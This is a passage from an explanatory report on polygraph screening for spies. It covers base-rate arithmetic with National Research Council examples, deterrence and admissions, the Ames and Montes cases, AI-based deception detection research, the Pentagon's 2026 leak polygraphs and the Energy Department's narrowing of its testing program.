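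Supporters and critics of the polygraph disagree less about its accuracy figures than they make it sound. Both accept that it performs better than chance in specific-incident tests, but they disagree about how much to trust the field data. That disagreement matters more to a court deciding whether to admit a suspect's test than to a weapons laboratory, because an estimate from criminal suspects does not show how the test performs on thousands of employees who are not suspected of anything.

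### Proposed replacements

Without aids, people can tell whether someone is lying about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Lie Detection*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, concludes that watching a person's behavior hardly helps. Methods based on what people say, bodily reactions or brain activity are more accurate, but still fall well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

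In 2002, the National Academies committee examined many alternatives to the polygraph, including brain measurements, voice analysis and facial expressions. Some showed promise, but none had outperformed the polygraph. Fienberg told the Senate in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (2003) that none had produced a scientific breakthrough and that the laboratories could not expect a quick technological fix.

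The committee thought computerized scoring could use more of the information in a polygraph chart than human examiners do, though such scoring had not yet improved results. It expected only modest gains from better interpretation, because no bodily reaction is unique to lying.

Machine learning has become far more powerful since then, and it can combine words, voice, face and eye movements in ways that no examiner could. Such a system still has to learn from statements known to be true or false. Volunteers can supply thousands of staged lies, but confirmed lies by spies during security interviews are very rare. A model trained on volunteers may learn to recognize people who are acting. Its developers would also need real cases to test it, a problem that polygraph researchers have never solved.

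A team at Manchester Metropolitan University developed Silent Talker, an early automated lie detection system, between 2000 and 2002. It uses a camera and a neural network to look for signs of lying in fleeting facial expressions. Its reported success rate has not exceeded 80 percent. In 2019, journalists tried a related system for screening travelers at European borders, and it almost immediately produced a false positive, judging a truthful person to be lying. A single trial can't establish an error rate, and reliable error rates from real use are hard to find for any of these methods.

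Many people still expect AI to succeed where the polygraph has not. A guest in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) predicted that AI would create a better tool. Defense One (2025) mentioned an assessment that this is a serious possibility but that the technology is nowhere near ready for use.

The Pentagon has been looking for such a tool. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, paid for research on detecting deception from eye movements, and its National Center for Credibility Assessment led the work. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* describes a system that measures tiny eye responses while a person answers questions on a screen, then produces a credibility score. According to a 2026 DCSA job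 notice, the center also oversees the quality of polygraph testing at more than 30 partner agencies, develops national training courses and tests "next-generation polygraph technologies". The National Academies committee had wanted a substantial part of this kind of research to go to an organization with no stake in any one technique.

As of July 2026, the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools to estimate people's trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Sternstein (2026) reports this in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, based on declassified slides and earlier Defense Department statements. Scientists, national security lawyers and AI auditors told her publication, Defense News, that such tools lacked scientific backing and would compound errors.

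The agency told Defense News that research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not use generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out facial coding, analysis of fleeting expressions and voice analysis, but said the Defense Department would keep monitoring these technologies in case they became useful. Its response did not address AI models that scan speech and writing for patterns of deception, which the slides also listed.

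## The arithmetic of searching for a few spies

The probability that an employee who fails the test is a spy depends on the base rate of spies as well as the accuracy index, as in the glaucoma example. Spies are presumably so rare that almost everyone who fails would be innocent, even if the test were much more accurate than a screening polygraph probably is.

### The formula

Suppose a laboratory tests N employees. Let p be the base rate of spies, s the test's sensitivity and f the share of innocent people who fail.

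- There are Np spies, and sNp of them fail.
- There are N(1 − p) innocent employees, and fN(1 − p) of them fail.

The predictive value is the number of spies who fail divided by the number of people who fail. N cancels out, which leaves:

predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem and applies to any screening test, whether at a weapons laboratory, a hospital or an AI company.

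The calculation is often easier in odds. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are p to (1 − p), and a failed test multiplies them by s/f. If 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of innocent people fail, a failed test multiplies the odds by five. But if only 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, the odds before the test are 1 to 999, and a failed test raises them only to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200.

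### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve in practice, and compared a sensitive cutoff with a lenient one.

| | Spies | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive cutoff: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Sensitive cutoff: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
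| Lenient cutoff: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient cutoff: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Everyone tested | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

With the sensitive cutoff, 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, so the predictive value is about 0.5 percent. The formula, 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), gives the same answer. With the lenient cutoff, 2 of the 41 people who fail are spies, so the predictive value is about 5 percent. Failing at the lenient cutoff is stronger evidence that someone is a spy, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

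The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but declaring everyone innocent without testing anyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Passing the lenient test is also very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Among the people who pass, about 1 in 1,245 is a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all employees.

The National Research Council also gives figures for a cutoff between these two, at which 5 spies and 340 innocent people fail. As the cutoff becomes more sensitive, more innocent people fail for each additional spy caught. Going from the lenient cutoff to the middle one catches three more spies and fails about 100 more innocent people for each. Going from the middle cutoff to the sensitive one catches another three and fails about 420 more innocent people for each. If the scores follow bell curves, catching a ninth spy would mean failing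 roughly 1,300 more innocent people.

The same test has a much higher predictive value in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones fail at the sensitive cutoff, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty.

Senator Jeff Bingaman applied the example to the Energy Department's program at the 2003 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. If the department tested 20,000 people, he said, about 3,000 innocent employees would face additional review, equal to almost half the workforce at Los Alamos. His figure assumes the sensitive cutoff; with the lenient one, about 80 innocent employees would face review.

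At the same hearing, Fienberg testified that someone who failed the department's test had a more than 99 percent chance of being truthful, and that a spy was far more likely to pass than to fail. In the council's example, the first statement is true only with the sensitive cutoff and the second only with the lenient one. But with a less accurate test, both can be true at the same cutoff. With an index of 0.80 and a cutoff that catches 20 percent of spies, the National Research Council calculates that 104 innocent people fail for each spy caught.

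### The 2 percent target

Nobody has measured how many spies a test would catch if it met the Energy Department's target of failing only about 2 percent of people, but a calculation gives a rough estimate.

If the scores of innocent people and spies form two bell curves of equal width, as the council assumed in its own examples, an accuracy index of 0.90 means that the centers of the curves are 1.81 standard deviations apart. To fail 2 percent of innocent people, the department would have to set the cutoff 2.05 standard deviations above the center of their curve. The cutoff would then be 0.24 standard deviations above the center of the spies' curve, and only about 40 percent of spies would score high enough to fail.

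In the National Research Council's example, about 200 people would then fail, including 4 of the 10 spies, and the other 6 would pass. With an accuracy index of 0.80, the test would catch only about 19 percent of the spies, or 2 of the 10. The council also reports that with an index of 0.90, a test that 3 percent of people fail catches 48 percent of spies, and one that 1 percent fail catches 30 percent.

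Sandia's seniors wrote that no technical evidence supported a false-positive rate as low as 2 percent. They were wrong about that, because an agency can make failures as rare as it likes by moving the cutoff. The Defense Department, for example, reported in 2001 that only 3 percent of 8,784 counterintelligence tests had produced a significant response or substantive information. The seniors also wrote that at such a low rate the test would probably not catch or deter anyone. That was an overstatement, since a test that catches two to four spies in ten has some use, but they were right that the Energy Department would be achieving its low failure rate by letting most spies pass.

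### Sandia's tree

The seniors drew their own calculation as a tree, starting with 5,000 employees and assuming that 1 percent were "subversives" and that the test was right 90 percent of the time for both groups:

- Of the 50 subversives, 45 fail and 5 pass.
- Of the 4,950 other employees, 495 fail and 4,455 pass.

So 540 people fail, and 495 of them, or 91.7 percent, are innocent. The predictive value is 8.3 percent.

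This result looks better for the polygraph than the council's because Sandia's seniors made two more favorable assumptions. They assumed ten times as many spies per employee. Their "90 percent accuracy" is also more generous than an accuracy index of 0.90, which with a balanced cutoff means being right about 82 percent of the time. On the bell-curve model, a test needs an index of about 0.965 to be right 90 percent of the time for both spies and innocent employees. At the council's base rate of 1 spy in 1,000, about 99 percent of the people who failed Sandia's test would be innocent.

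### What an investigation would have to achieve

Defenders of screening reply that nobody should lose a job over a failed test, because a failure only leads to further investigation. The National Research Council agreed that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, this was the only acceptable way to use the results. Whether this approach solves the problem depends on how good the investigation is.

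Suppose investigators had a follow-up check that multiplied the odds of guilt by 100 whenever it found evidence against someone. It might, for example, find such evidence against 80 percent of spies and only 0.8 percent of innocent people. In the council's example, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, it would give these results:

| First stage | Odds of guilt before the check | Chance of guilt if the check finds evidence | Spies who never face the check |
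|---|---|---|---|
| No polygraph, check everyone | 10 to 9,990 | 9% | 0 |
| Sensitive cutoff | 8 to 1,598 | 33% | 2 |
| About 2% fail (calculated) | 4 to 196 | 67% | 6 |
| Lenient cutoff | 2 to 39 | 84% | 8 |

If such a check existed, screening with the sensitive cutoff would be defensible. The department would have to investigate about 1,600 people instead of 10,000, and would end up with roughly 6 spies and 13 innocent people under serious suspicion. It could then watch those 19 more closely. It still couldn't fairly punish any of them on this evidence, because to be 90 percent sure that someone who failed at that cutoff was a spy, it would need a check that multiplied the odds of guilt by about 1,800.

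No one has shown that the department's follow-up came close to a factor of 100. Officials told the National Research Council that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested had shown a significant response and needed more charts or another test. The department cleared all 85 after they admitted minor infractions, such as "pillow talk", the examiners' term for telling a partner something classified. There may have been no spies among them, but if admitting a minor infraction was enough to satisfy an examiner, a spy could have been cleared the same way.

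The National Research Council also tried to find out how the department combined polygraph results with other evidence. Officials first said the manual for these decisions was restricted, then said they were still writing it. The council found no written standards for using polygraph results in personnel decisions at any agency.

### Why medical screening is different

Doctors also use imperfect tests to look for rare conditions, and the National Research Council gives mammograms and blood tests for prostate cancer as examples. Doctors usually set the cutoff of a cheap first test so that it misses few cases, then give people who test positive a more accurate but more expensive or invasive test, such as a biopsy. A false alarm can be frightening and the biopsy may hurt, but a doctor can examine the tissue for cancer.

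Airport officers can open a bag that looks suspicious on the X-ray, but investigators have no equally conclusive way to check an employee who fails a polygraph. They may find unexplained money or secret meetings, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the employee is loyal. According to the National Research Council, medical screening for very rare conditions depends on either a first test far more accurate than the polygraph or a more accurate second test, and polygraph screening has neither.

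The Energy and Defense Departments also seemed to use cutoffs that were too lenient for a first-stage test. Lenient cutoffs keep the number of investigations down, but most spies then pass and never reach the second stage. A doctor who wants to avoid missing cancers instead sends many healthy people for a second test.

An extra screening step before the polygraph could help. If some other method picked out 1,000 of the 10,000 employees, including 8 of the 10 spies, 0.8 percent of that group would be spies. With the sensitive cutoff, about 6 spies and 160 innocent people would then fail the polygraph, so almost 4 percent of those who failed would be spies. The council found no research on combining tests in this way, and knew of no test accurate enough to use as a step between the polygraph and a full investigation.

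### Testing people more than once

A second polygraph test would be very useful if its errors had nothing to do with those of the first. When an agency acts only against people who fail every test, the sensitivities multiply and so do the false-positive rates, as the National Research Council explains. With the sensitive cutoff and fully independent errors, the numbers would fall like this:

| Tests failed in a row | Spies | Innocent people | Predictive value |
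|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 41 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 76% |

So it would take three more failed tests to raise the odds slightly more than a check that multiplies them by 100, and about half of the spies who failed the first test would pass at least one of those three.

But polygraph errors are unlikely to be independent. A loyal scientist who reacts to a question about espionage because the accusation frightens him will probably react again on a retest, especially if he knows he failed the first time. Suppose half of the 1,598 innocent people who failed did so again, along with 7 of the 8 spies. The predictive value would rise only from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. A different kind of second test would help more if its errors had different causes.

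Agencies can also retest people over the years and investigate anyone who fails even once. This catches more spies but fails more innocent people. The National Research Council considered what would have happened if Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, had taken three tests during 15 years of spying. It assumed a test that left less than 1 percent of results unresolved, like the one the FBI was using in 2002. If each test had an independent 30 percent chance of catching him, as an index of 0.90 implies, the chance of catching him at least once would have been 66 percent. With an index of 0.80, it would have been 34 percent. The council thought he would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage. But a calm or well-trained spy may pass every test for the same reason, in which case these percentages are too high.

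### If spies are more common

The 10 spies in the council's example are an assumption, since nobody knows how many spies work at the laboratories. Raising their number improves the predictive value more than any plausible change in the test. The National Research Council calculated how many innocent people would fail for each spy caught:

| Base rate | Index 0.90, catching 80% | Index 0.90, catching 20% | Index 0.80, catching 80% | Index 0.80, catching 20% |
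|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 20 | 452 | 104 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 2.0 | 45 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

(The 208 differs slightly from the 200 in the earlier example, probably because of rounding.)

About 1 employee in 6 would have to be a spy for someone who fails with the sensitive cutoff to be as likely guilty as innocent. With the lenient cutoff, the proportion would be about 1 in 50, or roughly 190 spies among 10,000 employees. The National Research Council thought the true rate of major security threats was almost certainly far below 1 percent, even counting undetected spies. It noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If only 1 employee in 10,000 were a spy, about 1 in 2,000 people who failed with the sensitive cutoff would be guilty.

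Minor violations are much more common. People repeatedly told the National Research Council that almost everyone who has held a security clearance has broken some small rule. Energy Department examiners seemed to count an admission of pillow talk as a success for the test, and some program representatives cited the 85 admissions as evidence of high accuracy. But if nearly everyone has something to admit, examiners could have picked 85 people at random, questioned them just as hard and perhaps heard just as many admissions. The council suggested a similar comparison, questioning people who had passed as if they had failed.

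## Deterrence, admissions and missed spies

A screening program might be worth having even if examiners rarely identify a spy from the charts. Employees who expect a test may behave better, and some people confess when they take one. Polygraph researchers call these benefits utility, as distinct from accuracy, and agencies tend to cite them when critics criticize the test's accuracy.

### What the National Academies review accepted

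The National Research Council judged that polygraph testing "is likely to have some utility" for deterring security violations, getting more people to admit them, discouraging people who might be security risks from applying for jobs, and raising public confidence in the agencies. It based this judgment on "field reports and indirect scientific evidence".

Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the review, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in 2003 that his committee had heard many anecdotes about admissions but had never received the written documentation it needed to assess them. He said it had also found no scientific evidence that the polygraph deters anyone, but that nobody had seriously studied the question, especially for spies.

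According to the National Research Council, the polygraph's usefulness comes from what people believe about it, whether or not they are right. A program that fails very few people, like the Energy Department's, might therefore still deter violations and lead to admissions, even though most spies would pass.

The last benefit on the council's list, public confidence, is a doubtful one, because the country is no better protected if the test makes people feel safer without catching or deterring spies.

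### Experiments with a fake lie detector

Psychologists have studied the effect of belief with a machine that doesn't work. Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the method in 1971 and named it the "bogus pipeline" because the machine supposedly gives a direct line to what a person really thinks. The experimenter attaches electrodes to a volunteer and says the machine can read the volunteer's true attitudes from tiny muscle reactions. To make this convincing, the experimenter first asks questions that the volunteer has already answered on a questionnaire. An assistant has secretly copied those answers, so the machine appears to get them right. The experimenter then asks the questions that matter.

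People attached to such a machine tend to give less flattering answers about themselves. In an early experiment, white American students expressed more racial prejudice when attached to it. In a 1978 experiment, an accomplice gave students information about a test beforehand, and those attached to the machine were more likely to admit afterwards that they had received it. A 1993 review of two decades of these experiments found that the effect was real but modest.

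The experiments partly support the argument that polygraph screening is useful, since people who think a machine can expose their lies are more likely to tell the truth. They also show that admissions are not evidence that the polygraph is accurate, because a machine that measures nothing can prompt them too.

But the experiments don't measure deterrence. The volunteers admitted things they already thought or had done, and nobody tested whether the machine would have stopped them from doing anything. They also had little to lose, since a student who admits to prejudice may be embarrassed, but a spy who confesses goes to prison. Nobody had coached the volunteers either, whereas a foreign intelligence service can tell its agents how the test works.

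To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare violations among similar employees who do and do not expect a polygraph test, and find those violations without using the polygraph. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, a panel that reviewed security for the Defense Secretary and the director of central intelligence, listed deterrence as a research goal. At the 2003 hearing, Senator Jeff Bingaman asked Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, whether there was any reliable scientific evidence of deterrence. "I do not think we know that," McSlarrow replied. He believed the effect was significant, but called this an impression.

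### What people admit

There is much more evidence about admissions. The commission summarized it in a report that the American Polygraph Association (1994) reprinted in part. Officials at the CIA and the National Security Agency told the commission that the most important result of a polygraph session was more likely to be an admission than a chart reading. In 1991 an interagency group found that the polygraph brought out derogatory information in 70 percent of the cases where agencies used it, and called it the most productive source of such information. The CIA's medical office credited the agency's tests with detecting and screening out 50 to 75 percent of the most troubled applicants.

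"Derogatory information" is a broad category, however. Both agencies asked applicants about crime, drugs, drinking, money and mental health as well as spying, and the commission found that the questions on crime and drugs had always produced the most. Counterintelligence-scope tests appear to turn up far less; the Defense Department's figure for 2001 was 3 percent. The comparison is rough, because the Defense Department tested people who had already been through a background investigation.

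Some of the admissions gave agencies information they would not otherwise have had. Anthony Lapham, a member of the commission who wrote a separate statement, explained that the CIA and the National Security Agency had once done the background investigation before the polygraph. Too often, an applicant passed the investigation and then made disqualifying admissions during the polygraph. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission was sure that investigators would have caught the same applicants without the polygraph. Both could be right, since neighbors and court records may not reveal drug use that an applicant will admit to an examiner. Neither case shows how many people would have admitted the same things to a good interviewer without a polygraph.

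In a more recent example, a 2010 law required US Customs and Border Protection to give a polygraph to every applicant for its law-enforcement jobs, after smugglers had corrupted some of its officers. The Associated Press reported in January 2017 that about two-thirds of applicants failed, more than twice the average at eight other law-enforcement agencies. Applicants had admitted to drug use and other crimes, and a few to smuggling or to family ties with traffickers. Among these admissions, the closest case to a planted spy is an applicant working for a drug cartel.

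The failure rate could mean that the agency attracts many unsuitable people or that it rejects many suitable ones. If its test caught 80 percent of liars and failed 16 percent of truthful people, as in the National Research Council's example with the sensitive cutoff, almost 80 percent of applicants would have to be lying for two-thirds to fail. That could be true for questions about drugs and petty crime, since the Atlanta airport applicants lied about as often. If far fewer of the border agency's applicants were lying, its examiners must have been failing truthful people at a much higher rate than 16 percent.

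The claims about espionage are the most important and the hardest to check. McSlarrow told the Senate committee that other federal agencies had used screening to detect applicants whom foreign governments had directed to seek jobs with them. His written statement, in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, also lists what existing employees and contractors had admitted:

- knowingly giving classified information to foreign intelligence services
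- involvement in various stages of recruitment by such services
- unreported contacts with foreign intelligence officers
- attempts to contact foreign embassies or intelligence officers secretly
- serious thoughts of committing espionage, or plans to do so
- knowingly giving classified information to foreigners or to Americans without clearances

According to McSlarrow, these admissions and the investigations that followed had broken up some secret relationships with foreign intelligence officers and prevented others. If so, polygraph screening has stopped some spies, and the claim that it never catches any is probably wrong. But McSlarrow gave no numbers, dates or agency names. He had read classified summaries written by the agencies that ran the tests. The last item on his list could also include an employee who told a spouse something classified.

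Published polygraph screening results show hardly any espionage. The Atomic Energy Commission's figures for 1952 and the Energy Department's figures for its first 2,000 tests include no reported spies.

### Ames and Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He gave away the names of nearly all the CIA's important Soviet sources, and Moscow executed at least ten people. He passed polygraph tests in May 1986 and April 1991. The Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks* criticizes leak testing and uses Ames as its example of a spy who passed while working for a foreign government.

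Ames later said he had asked his Soviet contacts how to handle the test and that they told him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner. By the time of his second test, the CIA was looking for a traitor and a colleague had reported that Ames was living beyond his means. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost three years after the second test, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

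Ana Montes was already spying for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became one of its leading Cuba analysts. She passed a polygraph in March 1994. Her Cuban handlers had reportedly taught her to tense certain muscles during the test, but nobody can tell whether this helped her pass. In 1996 a colleague reported his suspicions about her to a security officer, who interviewed her and dropped the matter. The FBI arrested her on September 21, 2001. Among other things, she had given Cuba the identities of four American undercover officers. She pleaded guilty in 2002, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023.

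These cases show that a spy can pass more than once and go on to do great damage. The test could still be useful, since even a test that catches 40 percent of spies would often miss the same spy twice.

### Why counting spies gives no error rate

It is tempting to settle the matter by listing the known spies and counting how many passed. But nobody can work out the test's sensitivity without knowing about all the spies who took it, and the public never does. Suppose an agency tests 20 spies over several decades, with these results:

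| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessed, and the agency kept it secret | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exposed later in other ways, and publicly | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Never exposed | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| All spies tested | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The true sensitivity is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent, but neither the public nor the agency would get that figure from an honest count of the cases it knows about. The public knows of four spies, only one of whom failed, so it would estimate 25 percent. The agency also knows about the two who confessed, so it would count three failures among six spies and estimate 50 percent.

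The table doesn't include people who were deterred from spying, because they leave no record. Lists of known spies also provide no information about false positives.

### The danger in a pass

A spy who passes a polygraph does more harm if the result leads colleagues and security officers to relax. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to cut back on other methods, such as periodic reinvestigations and watching for violations. Fienberg called this the most serious problem with polygraph screening, and disagreed with the Energy Department's plan to treat false negatives as a secondary concern.

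The Joint Security Commission's report describes a September 1993 CIA study that listed, among the polygraph's benefits, that it let the agency use minimal internal security checks on its information systems and reduced the need for physical security measures in the United States. The FBI was by then investigating Ames, who had carried secrets out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, and arrested him five months later. Another 1993 study, by the CIA director's Counterintelligence Center, where Ames had worked in 1990 and 1991, concluded that the polygraph was a significant deterrent to espionage.

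Bag searches might not have stopped Ames, since he could have memorized names or hidden documents more carefully, but the agency was counting the absence of such checks as a saving. The commission's report, issued a week after his arrest, recommended keeping the polygraph. However, the commission worried that agencies short of money would rely more on the test and less on thorough investigations, making them more likely to hire or keep spies.

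Passing a lenient test barely lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, so it gives little reason to be less vigilant. The CIA seems to have given such a pass far more weight.

### The Pentagon's leak investigation of 2026

In July 2026, news organizations reported that the United States was rationing missile interceptors after several months of war with Iran. Administration officials denied the reports. Investigators then began giving polygraph tests to senior military staff to find out who had disclosed classified information about weapons stocks.

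In August, about 50 military officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which helps the country's top officers plan operations, took polygraph tests, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026). Examiners asked whether they had given unauthorized information to any journalist. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* puts the number tested at several dozen, including officials from Central Command and other combatant commanders. Very few people had known the details, and one source said there was concern that somebody might be working for a foreign intelligence service.

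General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not take a polygraph test, according to *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in leak hunt* (2026), an AFP report in The New Region. The Pentagon's spokesman would not discuss the leak investigation, but said the department took all leaks of classified information extremely seriously.

Two of CBS News' sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media. That is limited evidence that none of those tested was the leaker. Suppose there was an even chance that the leaker was among 50 people tested, and that 2 percent of innocent people and 40 percent of leakers fail the test. If all 50 passed, the chance that the leaker was among them would fall only from 50 percent to about 38 percent. The real figures are unknown, and a test about one leak should be more accurate than routine screening. But these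 examiners also asked about other national security matters, which made the session more like a screening test.

Officials and analysts told both news organizations that testing on this scale in a leak investigation was rare, perhaps unprecedented. The Pentagon had tried much the same thing, however, in January 1982. The New York Times (1982) reported that some defense officials had volunteered for tests to prove their innocence after President Reagan complained about leaks. Halloran's *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source* reported a week later that about 25 senior officials had taken them, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Navy secretary. Frank Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary, had started the tests and taken the first one himself. The tests did not reveal who had told reporters about military spending.

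Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also used polygraphs to look for leakers in 2025. He threatened to polygraph Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Lieutenant General Douglas Sims, the director of the Joint Staff, according to The Spokesman-Review. Hegseth later dropped a plan to promote Sims to four-star general, which angered senior officers who thought Sims had kept out of politics. The White House stopped those tests after an adviser complained, Fox News reported, citing the Washington Post. That October, the Pentagon planned nondisclosure agreements and random polygraph tests at its headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025).

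None of this stopped the leaks of July 2026, though nobody knows how many others it prevented. The tests in August did not stop officials from talking to reporters either. CBS News and the New York Times learned about the tests from unnamed officials while the leak investigation was still going on. Those officials may not have disclosed anything classified or taken a test themselves.

The financial cost of the investigation is not public but was probably small. Fifty sessions as long as the Energy Department's would take about 125 hours. The damage to trust could be much more serious, since the government was treating commanders as suspects while relying on them to run a war. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, warned about the certainty that polygraphs can seem to convey, and called the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill,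 2026).

### Can an agency be honest about the test?

McSlarrow told the senators that a polygraph "only deters if someone actually believes the polygraph has utility", so the more critics undermine its validity, the less it is likely to deter. The National Research Council's findings lead to the same problem with relying on deterrence. Belief that the test is highly accurate probably makes it more useful, but it also encourages officials who share that belief to trust a passing result.

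Ideally, then, employees would believe in the polygraph without the officials in charge believing in it too. This is hard to arrange because both groups read the same news, and the officials have often taken the test themselves. McSlarrow, the Energy Secretary and many of the Pentagon's senior officers had all done so. An agency that hid the error rates from its employees would also have to hide them from Congress and the public.

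Deceiving examinees also raises an ethical problem. The Joint Security Commission thought that without established validity the process looked more like trickery, since examiners get people to talk by warning them that the machine will catch a lie. It added that a practiced deceiver who didn't believe the warning might pass. Lapham asked in his statement whether the promise of detection was "an empty threat".

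His answer is the best reply to the dilemma. He thought the commission had wrongly treated validity as all or nothing, when the test was more accurate than a coin toss and less accurate than a blood test. If he was right, an agency could tell employees the truth about the test's accuracy and still deter some of them. People slow down for speed cameras they know are often switched off. A would-be spy who learned that the test catches 40 percent of spies would still face a serious risk, and repeated tests would increase that risk if their errors were at least partly independent.

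McSlarrow argued that every clearance procedure, including background checks, misses people, and he wanted the polygraph to be one layer in a "defense in depth". The test would then not have to deter or catch everyone, as long as the other layers stayed in place.

Publicity about the polygraph's errors doesn't seem to have destroyed belief in it. Applicants to the border agency were still making damaging admissions in the 2010s, long after the National Academies review came out, though there are no good figures on whether such admissions became less common after the review.

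The deterrence argument applies better to some people than to others. A modest chance of failing a test may well put off an employee tempted to take a document home or brag to a reporter. A committed spy will also consider what happens after a failure. If the department can't act on the charts alone and investigators rarely find anything else, the spy's sensible course is to stay calm and admit nothing. Spies would learn this from honest reporting of the error rates, although a competent intelligence service will already have told them.

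## How the Energy Department cut back its testing

Before the National Academies committee had finished its review, Congress ordered the Energy Department to create a new counterintelligence polygraph program. The order was in section 3152 of the 2002 defense act, written by Senators Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, which became law on December 28, 2001. The department had to take the review into account and propose regulations within six months of receiving it. The testing requirements of 1999 and 2000 would lapse 30 days after the Energy Secretary certified that the new regulations were fully in place.

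The program's stated purpose was "to minimize the potential for release or disclosure of classified data, materials, or information". This time, Congress did not list who had to take a test or mention screening. The department first took this wording as a reason to keep testing everyone, but in 2006 it adopted a rule that ended the routine tests given every five years.

### The April 2003 proposal

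The committee released its review in October 2002. On April 14, 2003, the department proposed to keep its polygraph rule unchanged. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that the rule covered about 16,000 employees, down from 20,000 before the department eliminated overlapping categories.

Officials gave their reasons in the Department of Energy's *Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003). They argued that the committee had weighed drawbacks and benefits by its own values, whereas Congress wanted the department to put protecting secrets ahead of limiting the harm from false positives and false negatives. They admitted that the polygraph was "far from perfect" but said it would identify some people who should not have access to secrets. They also did not want to seem to be relaxing controls on nuclear information while the country was at war in Iraq.

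This reasoning is weak. The committee's chairman, Stephen Fienberg, later objected that false negatives are themselves a serious threat to secrets. Almost any security measure would catch somebody. The department acknowledged that it did not have to take every protective step regardless of cost, but gave no figures for what its own tests had caught.

The department also claimed some support from the review. The committee had written that if an agency used polygraph screening, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. Officials called this the committee's "alternative conclusion" and said the department already worked this way. But the committee had advised against screening and was only setting a condition for agencies that used it anyway.

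The Department of Energy's press release *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003) also reported that 97.1 percent of responses to a survey of examinees were favorable. This is weak evidence of what employees thought, because the survey was voluntary and they filled it in right after a test that could affect their access to their work.

Munger reported in the Knoxville News-Sentinel article *DOE Plan Keeps the Lie Detector* that at least 2,000 Oak Ridge employees were subject to the tests. Most of them apparently worked at Y-12, where the Atomic Energy Commission had given up screening 50 years earlier. Douglas Hinckley, by then head of the department's counterintelligence programs, told Munger that the tests were mainly for deterrence and declined to say how many people had failed.

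### McSlarrow's plan

Most of the public comments on the proposal were critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to review the policy. McSlarrow consulted the three laboratory directors, most often Paul Robinson of Sandia, who had commissioned the senior scientists' study in 1999. He described his ideas to the directors and asked them to tell him why he was wrong. He told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on September 4, 2003, that people had been glad to do so.

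McSlarrow told the senators that the National Academies review had changed his mind, though probably not as much as its authors would have liked. He planned to cut mandatory screening from a possible 20,000 people to about 4,500. He looked for secrets valuable enough to justify such an unreliable test and settled on Top Secret information, which the government defines as information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Probably fewer than 1,000 people in the weapons complex had routine access to the department's own Top Secret information. The rest of the 4,500 would include intelligence and counterintelligence staff and people in Special Access Programs. Guards and drivers would no longer face a test just because they handled nuclear material.

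About 6,000 more people would be eligible for random tests. They included security staff, people with routine access to certain data on weapon controls and vulnerabilities, and the administrators of classified computer systems. The department would test only a small share of them each year.

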